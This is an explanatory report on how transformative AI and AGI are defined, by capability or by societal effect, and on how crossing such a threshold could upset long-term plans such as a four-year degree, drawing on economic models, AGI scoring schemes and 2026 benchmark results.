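# Transformative AI defined as full human-level intellectual capability, and what it does to multi-year planning

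## What the threshold is and what a multi-year plan assumes

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which in May 2016 was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. To judge how much a technology could matter, Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the developments in history that had changed human life most and asked whether AI could match them.

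In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant a smaller change than intended, probably because of talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. On those measures, the industrial revolution was a much larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars.

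Nobody can apply a definition based on historical effect when a new AI system appears, because it may take years to learn whether the system began a new era. People can test what the system does, so a narrower definition is based on ability. In this report, "the threshold" means full human-level intellectual capability, meaning that AI can do virtually any intellectual task a person can do, at least as well. This excludes physical work such as bricklaying.

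The two readings overlap but are not equivalent. Karnofsky noted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was usually defined at the time as a machine able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and he deliberately defined "transformative AI" more broadly. A system that was brilliant at scientific research and poor at everything else could transform the world without coming near the threshold. A system could also cross the threshold inside one company's data centre and, at least for a while, change almost nothing outside it.

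### Three stages, and two forecasters who are both right

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the policy institute RAND (2026), distinguishes three stages. The first is capability, when some system can do a task, probably in the laboratory of the firm that made it. The second is deployment, when people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third is the onset of societal transformation, when the capability begins to measurably change productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

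In their example, a computer scientist predicts "AGI by 2030", where AGI means systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level (a somewhat lower bar than the threshold). An economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both can be right, because the computer scientist is dating the first stage and the economist the third. Hospitals, insurers and ministries could plausibly take fifteen years to reorganise around a new tool. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across the sector lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. If AI took even the short end of that range, a capability that appeared in 2030 would show up in productivity around 2050, and the economist's date would be slightly too early.

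AI may not spread that slowly. Software travels over the internet, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough system might help with its own installation. They warn planners not to assume that the old gaps will last. The distinction between stages matters even if the gaps shrink to months, because different stages affect different plans. A bank's security plan is in trouble as soon as a hostile party has a system that can break it, however few other people use AI, whereas a plan that depends on accountants' pay is safe until employers change what they do.

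### How long a plan really is

Two measures of time matter for any plan. The planning horizon is how far ahead a person or institution makes commitments, assuming conditions will stay roughly predictable. It is often five years for a company and may be thirty for a household with a mortgage. The payoff time is the time between starting a plan and getting most of its benefit.

People tend to underestimate how long a project takes to have an effect because they count only the part that feels like work. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. That includes planning it, winning a contract, writing it, waiting for the publisher, and then waiting another year or more for readers to act on it. Ord's other examples of slow work include a PhD, a major career change and founding an organisation.

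A university degree is a more common plan than any of these. *Is College Still Worth It?* (2025), a post by Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, puts the cost of a four-year degree for the typical American student at $180,000. Only about $30,000 of that is tuition, fees and books after grants. The other $150,000 is the pay the student would have earned by going straight to work from high school. The median graduate with a bachelor's degree makes about $80,000 a year, against $47,000 for the median worker with only a high school diploma, a premium of a little over $32,000. Abel and Deitz calculate an annual return of 12.5 percent, well above the 8 percent or so that shares have paid over the long run.

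A student who enrolled in a four-year degree in the autumn of 2026 would break even in about 2036, because at $32,000 a year the graduate needs between five and six years of work to recover the $180,000. The premium runs over a working life of more than forty years, and half of the money arrives only after twenty of them, around 2050. This arithmetic is crude. It ignores interest and treats the premium as flat, although it tends to grow over a career, so the real break-even probably comes later. A fifth year of study raises the total cost to $272,000 and cuts the return to about 9 percent, according to the companion post, Liberty Street Economics' *When College Might Not Be Worth It* (2025).

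### What the student is counting on

The student is assuming several things that aren't in the prospectus: that the gap in wages will last, that the costs are what they seem, that the chosen skills will stay scarce, that the competition will be other graduates, and that the laws about who may do which job will stay roughly the same.

The return on a degree depends mostly on the wage gap. To get the promised return, a student needs something like today's premium to last until about 2070. That was a reasonable bet for a long time, and the return to college has stayed between 12 and 13 percent for three decades. But the headline return makes the bet look safer than it is. If the premium vanished five years after graduation, the student would have gained $160,000 from a degree that cost $180,000. Many graduates have no margin for a decline even now. Liberty Street Economics puts the return at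 2.6 percent for those at the 25th percentile of graduate earnings.

Could AI at the threshold close the gap? Economists have modelled the question, and their answers differ in an instructive way. Anton Korinek, in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), writes the output of an economy with AGI as

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where Y is output, A the level of technology, K capital, L human labour, and M machines, meaning both computing power and robots. The plus sign between L and M does the work. It makes a machine a perfect substitute for a worker, so that building more machines has the same effect on wages as a flood of new workers would. As machines accumulate, the value of labour falls and wages fall with it.

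Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from a similar premise but reaches a less bleak conclusion about wages. If a computer needs a certain amount of computing power ("compute") to reproduce an hour of a person's work, then a person who does that work frees the same amount of compute for other uses. The person's wage settles at the value of the compute saved. In this model, wages stay positive and are on average higher than before AGI. But the share of income that goes to workers tends to zero, because output grows with the stock of compute while wages do not.

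The two models differ on whether the graduate ends up poorer. In both, however, a graduate's pay stops depending on how few people have the training, which matters more for the student's plan. In Restrepo's model, the graduate premium becomes the difference between the compute cost of reproducing a graduate's work and that of reproducing a school-leaver's. The first cost isn't necessarily higher. If an accountant's work costs less to reproduce than an electrician's, the accountant earns less, regardless of what the degree cost.

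Both models also go beyond the threshold by assuming that machines can do physical as well as intellectual work. Korinek supposes that physical capability follows soon after intellectual capability, and Restrepo supposes that computers can control whatever hardware the job needs. Restrepo's results describe the state the economy approaches as compute grows without bound. They give no reason to expect that state by 2036 or any other particular year.

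Among subjects of study, engineering, mathematics and computing, and business and economics currently bring the highest returns in the New York Fed's figures, and education brings especially low ones. A student who picks computing for the money is betting that quantitative skill will stay scarce. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models what happens when someone makes that kind of bet using past prices. An education planner divides a fixed amount of teaching time between two skills and values each at a fixed historical price. As AI improves, teaching one of the skills looks more worthwhile at the old price, so the planner keeps giving it more hours, unaware that AI has also changed what the market pays for it. The example is artificial, but most people who choose a course of study have little to go on except past wages.

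Nearly one in three American college students are changing career plans because of AI, according to an August 2026 survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (Stillman, 2026, *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI*). Their new plans have the same problem as the old ones, because they also take years and depend on a guess about which skills will stay scarce.

The other assumptions are a mixed lot:

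- **Rivals.** A new graduate normally competes with other people, each of whom took two decades to raise and educate. Once a system can do the job, its owner can run as many copies as the available compute allows. AI at the threshold could upset this assumption very thoroughly.
- **Costs.** Most of the price of a degree is forgone wages, so this is a second bet on wages in disguise. If AI pushed down the pay of school-leavers while the student was still in class, the degree would get cheaper in the economist's sense. The student loan would stay the same size.
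- **Laws.** A capable machine does not repeal a licensing rule. If the law says that a human being must sign the prescription or teach the class, then it protects that job until legislators change it. They might do so quickly, or they might add new protections. Here AI acts only through politics, which makes this assumption the hardest to judge.

AI may barely affect some parts of the plan. Many students want to learn the subject, or want the work for reasons that have little to do with pay, so their decision was never mainly a calculation of financial return.

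AI can also make a long plan turn out better than expected. A company that spends ten years getting a power station approved, financed and built is also relying on the price of electricity, the cost of borrowing, the permit and the other plants in the region staying as they are. But if growth comes to depend on the stock of compute, as it does in Restrepo's model, demand for electricity will rise, and the station could be worth far more than its builders expected. Their forecast would still have been wrong, and a plan is unreliable when its results could be much better or much worse than the planner had reason to expect.

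### Dates, speeds and the two questions

Three more terms help distinguish the forecasts that matter for such plans. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will cross a stated threshold, best given as a probability for each year. Takeoff is the period in which AI advances from roughly human level to far beyond it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its invention to wide, productive use.

AI can improve quickly (takeoff) without spreading quickly through the economy (diffusion), and the reverse. Sarma and colleagues describe one world in which AI improves very fast inside laboratories while the economy outside hardly changes, and another in which modest improvements reach everyone at once. The student who breaks even in 2036 would have quite different experiences in the two worlds, even if AI crossed the threshold in the same year in both.

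Ord writes in the Forethought essay that plans which reach fruition after transformative AI "are likely to be significantly disrupted". This is nearly true by definition, because Ord places the threshold for transformative AI at the point where AI is capable enough to bring dramatic changes to civilisation, and such changes would leave few plans unaffected. If the threshold is instead defined by an ability, the claim could turn out false. We then need to settle where exactly the threshold lies and whether crossing it makes plans like the student's unreliable.

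## Defining the threshold by what the system can do

The best argument for defining the threshold by ability is that it gives planners the longest warning. A tester can find out within days of a model's release whether it can reconcile a set of accounts. A student planning to train as an accountant would much rather learn now that a system can do the job than in ten years that accountants' pay has collapsed.

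A testable definition also lets people compare forecasts. In AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, two researchers complain that there may be as many estimates of AGI's arrival as there are people in the field, and that those people don't agree on what AGI is. Sarma and colleagues report survey medians that differ by decades depending on the definition. Yet prominent people still use the term without defining it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived" and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

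### The choices inside a definition

"Virtually any intellectual task a person can do" doesn't specify which person. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" as one that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes a much harder test from DeepMind's chief executive, which is whether a system trained only on what physicists knew in 1911 can derive general relativity.

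The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to standards that almost no human meets, because people then cite how far AI falls short of them as proof that it is far below human level. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that Legg's bar is too low, and he considers it a quiet retreat from the standard the two men had discussed a year earlier. For the accounting student, Marcus is closer to right. The typical adult can't audit a company, so a system could match the typical adult at everything without affecting auditors' jobs.

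A threshold set at the human median can be surprisingly high. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes giving the same tests of ten mental faculties to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. It describes a system above the human median in all ten as matching at least half of the sample. But most people are below the median in at least one faculty. If the ten faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them (0.5^10). Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but surely well under half.

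The next choice is which tasks count. Most definitions exclude physical work. Some cover only work that someone would pay for, and some require the ability to learn a job as well as do it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, includes learning in his test. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026), he proposes that a judge design several days of work for an AI or a skilled professional with a computer, a browser and Zoom. The work may start with a period of training. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the AGI label early, also wants efficient learning. He says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet first.

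A threshold based on ability can easily leave out cost and speed. A system that did an accountant's work for ten times an accountant's salary would pass most ability tests but wouldn't replace any accountants. The number of copies matters too, since an expert-level system would add a new workforce if its owner could run a million copies, but only the equivalent of one more expert if the owner could run just one.

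A definition also has to specify whether one system must do everything. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society rightly warns against crediting Astra with what a stronger model did. But an employer doesn't care whether it takes one system or three to do a job, as long as all three are for sale.

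The best-known definitions combine these choices in different ways. Large surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). OpenAI's 2018 charter and Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" both appear in a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Ajeya Cotra described the "virtual professional" in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described "powerful AI" in a 2024 essay and summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

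| Definition | Compared with whom | Which tasks | Cost, speed and copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Most people | Cognitive tasks people typically perform | Not specified |
| Levels of AGI (Google DeepMind) | Five levels, from unskilled people to better than every skilled person | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Not specified |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans in general | Most economically valuable work, done with high autonomy | Not specified |
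| Virtual professional (Cotra) | An intelligent, educated person | Nearly all productive work possible from a networked computer | About 100 times human speed, at similar or lower cost |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Not specified |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Nobel Prize winners, in most relevant fields | Anything a person could do working remotely, including jobs of days or weeks | 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies |
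| HLMI (researcher surveys) | Human workers | Every task, physical ones included | Cheaper than human workers |

The threshold of full human-level intellectual capability lies above minimal AGI and a little below TED-AI. "Any intellectual task a person can do" includes tasks that only specialists can do, so a system has to match specialists at them, though it needn't beat the best specialist in the world. METR's working definition is close to this, requiring AI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months.

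### One definition turned into a score

Unlike most definitions, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) produces a number. It sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides that standard into parts using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have built over a century. Psychologists give many people many tests, look for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together, and treat each group as measuring one ability. The map has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

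Hendrycks and colleagues sorted human abilities, excluding physical ones, into ten domains worth ten points each. A system's total is a percentage, and 100 percent means AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
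| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
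| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, beliefs and planning, half marks for induction, and nothing for adaptation. One adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the subject sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right.

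The definition specifies tasks and gives examples, but it has no fixed question set. A grader can therefore reword a question to catch a model that has memorised the answer, and can use better tests as they appear. However, two honest graders may give the same system different scores.

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Of those points, 19 came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing, and none came from either kind of long-term memory. That pattern is more informative than the total, which depends heavily on how one weights the domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this criticism, arguing that the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, but the scorer chooses the weights, how to combine the scores, and how to adapt human tests to machines. If one drops memory storage as unfair to machines, GPT-5 scores 63. If one instead triples its weight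 and shrinks the other nine domains equally, GPT-5 scores 44. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are not the only reasonable choice.

They also say the score does not directly predict automation. It measures general mental ability and leaves out the specialised know-how that employers pay for, so the student could not conclude even from a score of 100 percent alone that AI could do an accountant's job.

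Nobody appears to have published a score for a model released in 2026. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the original table. A current model would probably score well above the earlier 57 percent.

### Ninety percent, and unable to do the job

A system that earns full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage would score 90 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example and compare the system's condition to amnesia.

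Suppose the system works as an account manager at an insurance broker. On Monday it reads a client's file in seconds and drafts an excellent renewal letter. The client mentions that she is selling her boat and hates phone calls. On Tuesday a colleague explains how the firm likes its reports laid out. By Thursday the system still writes superbly, but it has retained none of this, so it phones the client about the boat. A person with the same education and the same inability to retain new information could not keep the job, because most of an account manager's value is knowledge that builds up over months.

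Engineers can work around the gap by putting the whole history of the account into the model's context window (the text it can consider at once) or by letting it search a store of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. They argue that, in the systems of 2025, long contexts were expensive, overloaded the model's attention and failed on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated knowledge. Any workaround has to be good enough for the particular job, and an overall score can't show whether it is.

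The plain average is partly to blame, because it lets a surplus in one ability cancel a shortage in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored the same profiles in a way that penalises imbalance. A standard family of averages shows how much difference this can make:

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here the x's are the ten domain scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest scores count for more, and the result approaches the lowest score. A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the last has an ordinary average of 91, a geometric mean (the limit as p approaches 0) of 79, a harmonic mean (p = −1) of 53, and a minimum of 10.

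No value of p is correct for every job. A translator with a poor memory for faces loses very little, so a high value suits translation. The account manager's job is close to the minimum. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's whole profile alongside its score, and the profile is much more useful for planning.

### The argument that AI is already there

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Erika Johnson sets out the steps of their argument in the university's account.

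They begin by ruling out some requirements for general intelligence. It can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no individual has either. It also needn't work the way a human brain does or involve a body. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They then judge AI as we judge people, by increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. Leading models had already reached these two tiers. The third, superhuman tier is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence,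 current LLMs do too" (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT).

Critics point out that these models make things up. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too, but we don't conclude that they lack intelligence. They also think that demands for perfect reliability or instant learning come from industry's desire for profitable products and have little to do with what intelligence is.

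The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the argument moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though they were the same thing. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object much more strongly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply in *Nature*. They write that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that its supporters have replaced that with success on benchmarks, which developers can train for.

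They also argue that very different processes can produce the same answer. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures are new to them, but nobody concludes that pigeons think abstractly. In an experiment on rating the reliability of news outlets, language models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently.

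For planning, a difference in process matters only when it changes results. It does here, because an editor who employs a fact-checker is paying largely for the times when the right answer is "we don't know". Other parts of the reply soon became outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI proofs of scattered open problems as fast recombination of known techniques, but the Navier–Stokes result came later the same year.

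Chen and colleagues are probably right about the bar they set for general intelligence, but that bar is lower than full human-level intellectual capability. A bright school-leaver has general intelligence and can't yet do most professional jobs. An employer values her ability to learn one of them over a few years and keep what she learns. A model with expert knowledge but no lasting memory has roughly the reverse profile. Calling both generally intelligent is fair, but it doesn't establish which jobs either can do.

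### What the models of late 2026 can and cannot do

AI systems change so quickly that any list of their failures may soon be out of date. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small interactive worlds with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The scoring squares the ratio of human steps to the system's steps, so a system that takes ten times as many steps as a human scores 1 percent. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, human testers solved every world at the first attempt, and the best AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37 percent.

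Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard set-up, at a cost of $26,000 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With different connecting software, it scored 99.9 percent and used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent in the non-standard set-up (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

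The gap between Astra's two scores comes mostly from memory. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other set-up preserves its reasoning from one request to the next, which raised the score by 37 points. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what customers use. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A planner should go by the best set-up that anyone can buy, while recognising that preserving reasoning through a puzzle is much easier than remembering a client for three years.

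Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but no proof of AGI. He expects the model to do best where a computer can check the answer and to run into trouble with open-ended work. The other scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and in AGI Society's comparison fit that expectation fairly well:

- 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems
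- 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary use of a computer
- 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam
- 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of workplace automation

These figures don't include human scores for comparison, and a competent office worker might not get 100 percent on AutomationBench either. They are good evidence that Astra's ability is uneven, but weaker evidence of how far it falls short of people.

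AI systems have clearly met some definitions already. METR's briefing places even the earlier ChatGPT and Gemini models at "Emerging AGI", the lowest of Google DeepMind's levels. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that we got AGI "when we started to have language", because a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Models also meet Chen and colleagues' expert tier, and OpenAI's unreleased system arguably meets their superhuman tier.

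Minimal AGI is the threshold where it is hardest to tell whether current systems qualify. Under Legg's proposed test, a system must first pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to it must then search for months without finding a weak point. No lab has published the results of such a search, and Legg still speaks of minimal AGI as something to come. Current systems also need purpose-built external storage to remember what they learned last month, while typical adults do not.

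OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Taken literally, that work includes nursing and plumbing, and no current system qualifies. Whether any system qualifies on office work alone is still an open question, and OpenAI has not helped to settle it. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, the company released no Astra result for GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks.

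Astra falls short of Cotra's virtual professional, at least on speed. It takes about 40 minutes to do an OSWorld 2.0 task, which would be a hundred times faster than a person only if the task took a person about 67 hours. Powerful AI may exist in mathematics, but Amodei's definition requires Nobel-level ability in most relevant fields and independent work over weeks, and no published result for Astra comes near to showing that. Astra's score of 41 percent on workplace automation is hard to reconcile with calling it TED-AI. HLMI includes physical work and remains well out of reach.

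Public models have not crossed the threshold of doing virtually any intellectual task at a specialist's level, although they have passed that level in mathematics and some kinds of reasoning. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd judged the systems of early 2026 "impressively general, but not yet AGI", which still seems about right.

### Living with uneven ability

The main difficulty for every definition of this kind is that a threshold is either met or not, while AI systems' abilities are uneven. The systems are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, and the gaps may not all close at the same time.

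Defenders of capability definitions can point out, as Chen and colleagues do, that people's abilities are uneven too. That is true but only partly reassuring. People on a team can cover for each other because they usually have different weaknesses, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so adding more copies doesn't help. Employers have also had centuries to design jobs around what people are bad at, and only a few years to do it for machines.

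Another reply is that tools will fill the gaps. Agüera y Arcas notes that language models can already call on other programs for what they do badly. Performance on ARC-AGI-3, for example, jumped after a change in software. A product may therefore not share the weaknesses of the bare model it uses.

It is best to define the threshold by a system's weakest relevant ability instead of its average ability. Legg does this by searching for weak points. Burnell and colleagues do it too, since they expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some things most people can do. This threshold is demanding, but a system that met it could do virtually any intellectual task.

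Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social understanding and a system's knowledge of its own limits, which weakens the claim that the threshold is easy to test. These abilities are among those most in doubt, and employers rely on them when they leave someone alone with a client. A tester can tell within a week that a new model is brilliant at mathematics, but finding out whether it can be trusted with a long and messy job may take about as long as the job.

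A threshold set by a system's weakest ability is also reached late. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems able to run sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids and banks. A bank's security plan could therefore fail while the account manager's job is still safe. The student's plan instead depends on whether a system can learn a firm's clients and habits over a year, and notice when the books look wrong in a way nobody has described to it.

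## Defining the threshold by effects, and the case against any threshold

A system could pass every test of that kind without affecting accountants' pay for years, and the student's plan fails only if that pay falls. This is the main reason to define transformative AI by its effects. Karnofsky also had a reason as a funder, because he was comparing AI with other causes by how many people each would affect and how deeply. For that purpose, it hardly mattered whether a machine could do everything a person can.

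Comparisons with the industrial revolution leave a lot to judgement, as Karnofsky admitted, so he added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- AI that can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution
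- AI that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology built around AI that is advanced enough to be the main cause of such a change itself

Only the description of surveillance and weapons is mainly about effects. The one about jobs is a capability test with a price limit, which a system could meet on the day its developer finished training it, before it had replaced any workers. Karnofsky expected such a system to transform the economy, but that is a prediction about its effects. The description of automated science mixes capability and effects. A tester could in principle check whether AI can replace the scientists, but historians might take decades to decide whether to credit it with a new era.

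The jobs test sensibly includes a date. People move to new tasks as machines take over old ones, so without a date AI might never pass a test of "most jobs", however much work it did. Measuring wages instead of jobs also changes the result, because a corporate lawyer then counts for far more than a farm labourer. Software that can't do manual work could plausibly reach half of the world's wages long before it reached half of the world's jobs.

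Later writers have kept the word "transformative" but often define it more by what AI can do. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term to AGI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), he would apply it once AI passes an "Economic Turing Test" for half of all jobs, weighted by money. As the name suggests, the test is whether a machine can pass for a paid worker. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the term for algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than people and so, "if implemented", automate all human labour. The phrase "if implemented" covers every step between developing the algorithms and employers using them.

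Even Ord, who chose his threshold for its effects, includes an ability among his three examples in the Forethought essay. That example is AI that could take over from humanity if its aims conflicted with ours. In the other two, AI has already changed the world, either by making half of all people permanently unemployable or by doubling the global rate of technological progress.

### How large a change

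Muehlhauser's charts also show a larger change after the industrial revolution than after the Scientific Revolution or the later waves of technology called the second and third industrial revolutions. A tool that makes offices somewhat more productive would be a far smaller change.

In a footnote to the charts, Muehlhauser wrote that he did not expect AI's full impact to appear within a few decades. But he thought there was a decent chance that developments in those decades would "lock in" the impact, just as the industrial revolution's may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it was still to come. Waiting for effects is therefore harder to justify, since a family choosing a trade for a son in 1810 would have found little sign of the industrial revolution's impact in the available figures.

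A change much smaller than the industrial revolution can also ruin a plan, so planners need a finer scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, start from "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo however much will, knowledge and resources it had. Electricity is an example, since trying to get rid of it now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. They then separate three levels by how broad and extreme the change is.

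| Level | What changes for good | Historical examples | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, usually with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Automated decision-making, machines that people direct in ordinary language |
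| Radically transformative | The long-run course of human well-being and progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks, or much of science |

Only the radical level matches Karnofsky's definition, but an effect on the level of electricity's would be enough to ruin the student's plans. Electric light put lamplighters out of work without bringing about a new stage of civilisation. AI could do the same to junior auditors, and a forecaster using Karnofsky's definition could still correctly report that transformative AI had not arrived.

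Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that the levels need not come in order. Nuclear weapons did not lead to anything broader, at least not directly, and a radical change could come without smaller ones as a warning. They define each level by a technology's *potential* to cause the change, because nobody can know in advance whether a given system will do so. This means a planner applying the scale today has to go back to judging what systems can do.

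### Each without the other

Suppose a government records every phone call but has only enough officers to listen to one in ten thousand. It then buys a system that transcribes all the calls and lists the callers who are organising against it. The system can't audit a company, is not good at physics and may learn nothing after it is installed. Even so, the opposition can no longer organise by phone without being identified, and it may soon collapse.

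Karnofsky had this sort of case in mind when he suggested that cheaper interpretation of surveillance data could make AI transformative without it matching the full range of human abilities. He added that whether it counted would depend on how it played out. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place surveillance at the narrow level but concede that it could belong higher if it led to lasting authoritarian rule. Whichever level is right, a newspaper in that country would have to abandon its five-year plan, and it could not have foreseen this from any score for general intelligence.

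The opposite case, in which the ability exists and hardly anyone uses it, has already happened on a small scale. The OpenAI model that found the Navier–Stokes proof was stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and nobody outside the company could use it. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests, and it limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. But ordinary paying customers were due to get Astra within days, so these examples show that a gap between ability and use can occur but give little evidence of how long one would last for a system at the threshold.

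In medicine, the gap could last much longer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that AI will transform society quickly, discuss this case in "AGI is not a milestone", a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people. They think we shouldn't and won't, so AI could not do the researcher's job however capable it became. They call this an extreme example but expect similar obstacles in virtually every job.

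In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that *could* do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that *does* half of them. Even a short gap wouldn't guarantee a transformation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which is mostly about how AI might progress beyond human level, leaves open the possibility that AGI will matter about as much as the internet or the smartphone, and that societies can adapt to the pace of change.

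### Why nobody may notice the crossing

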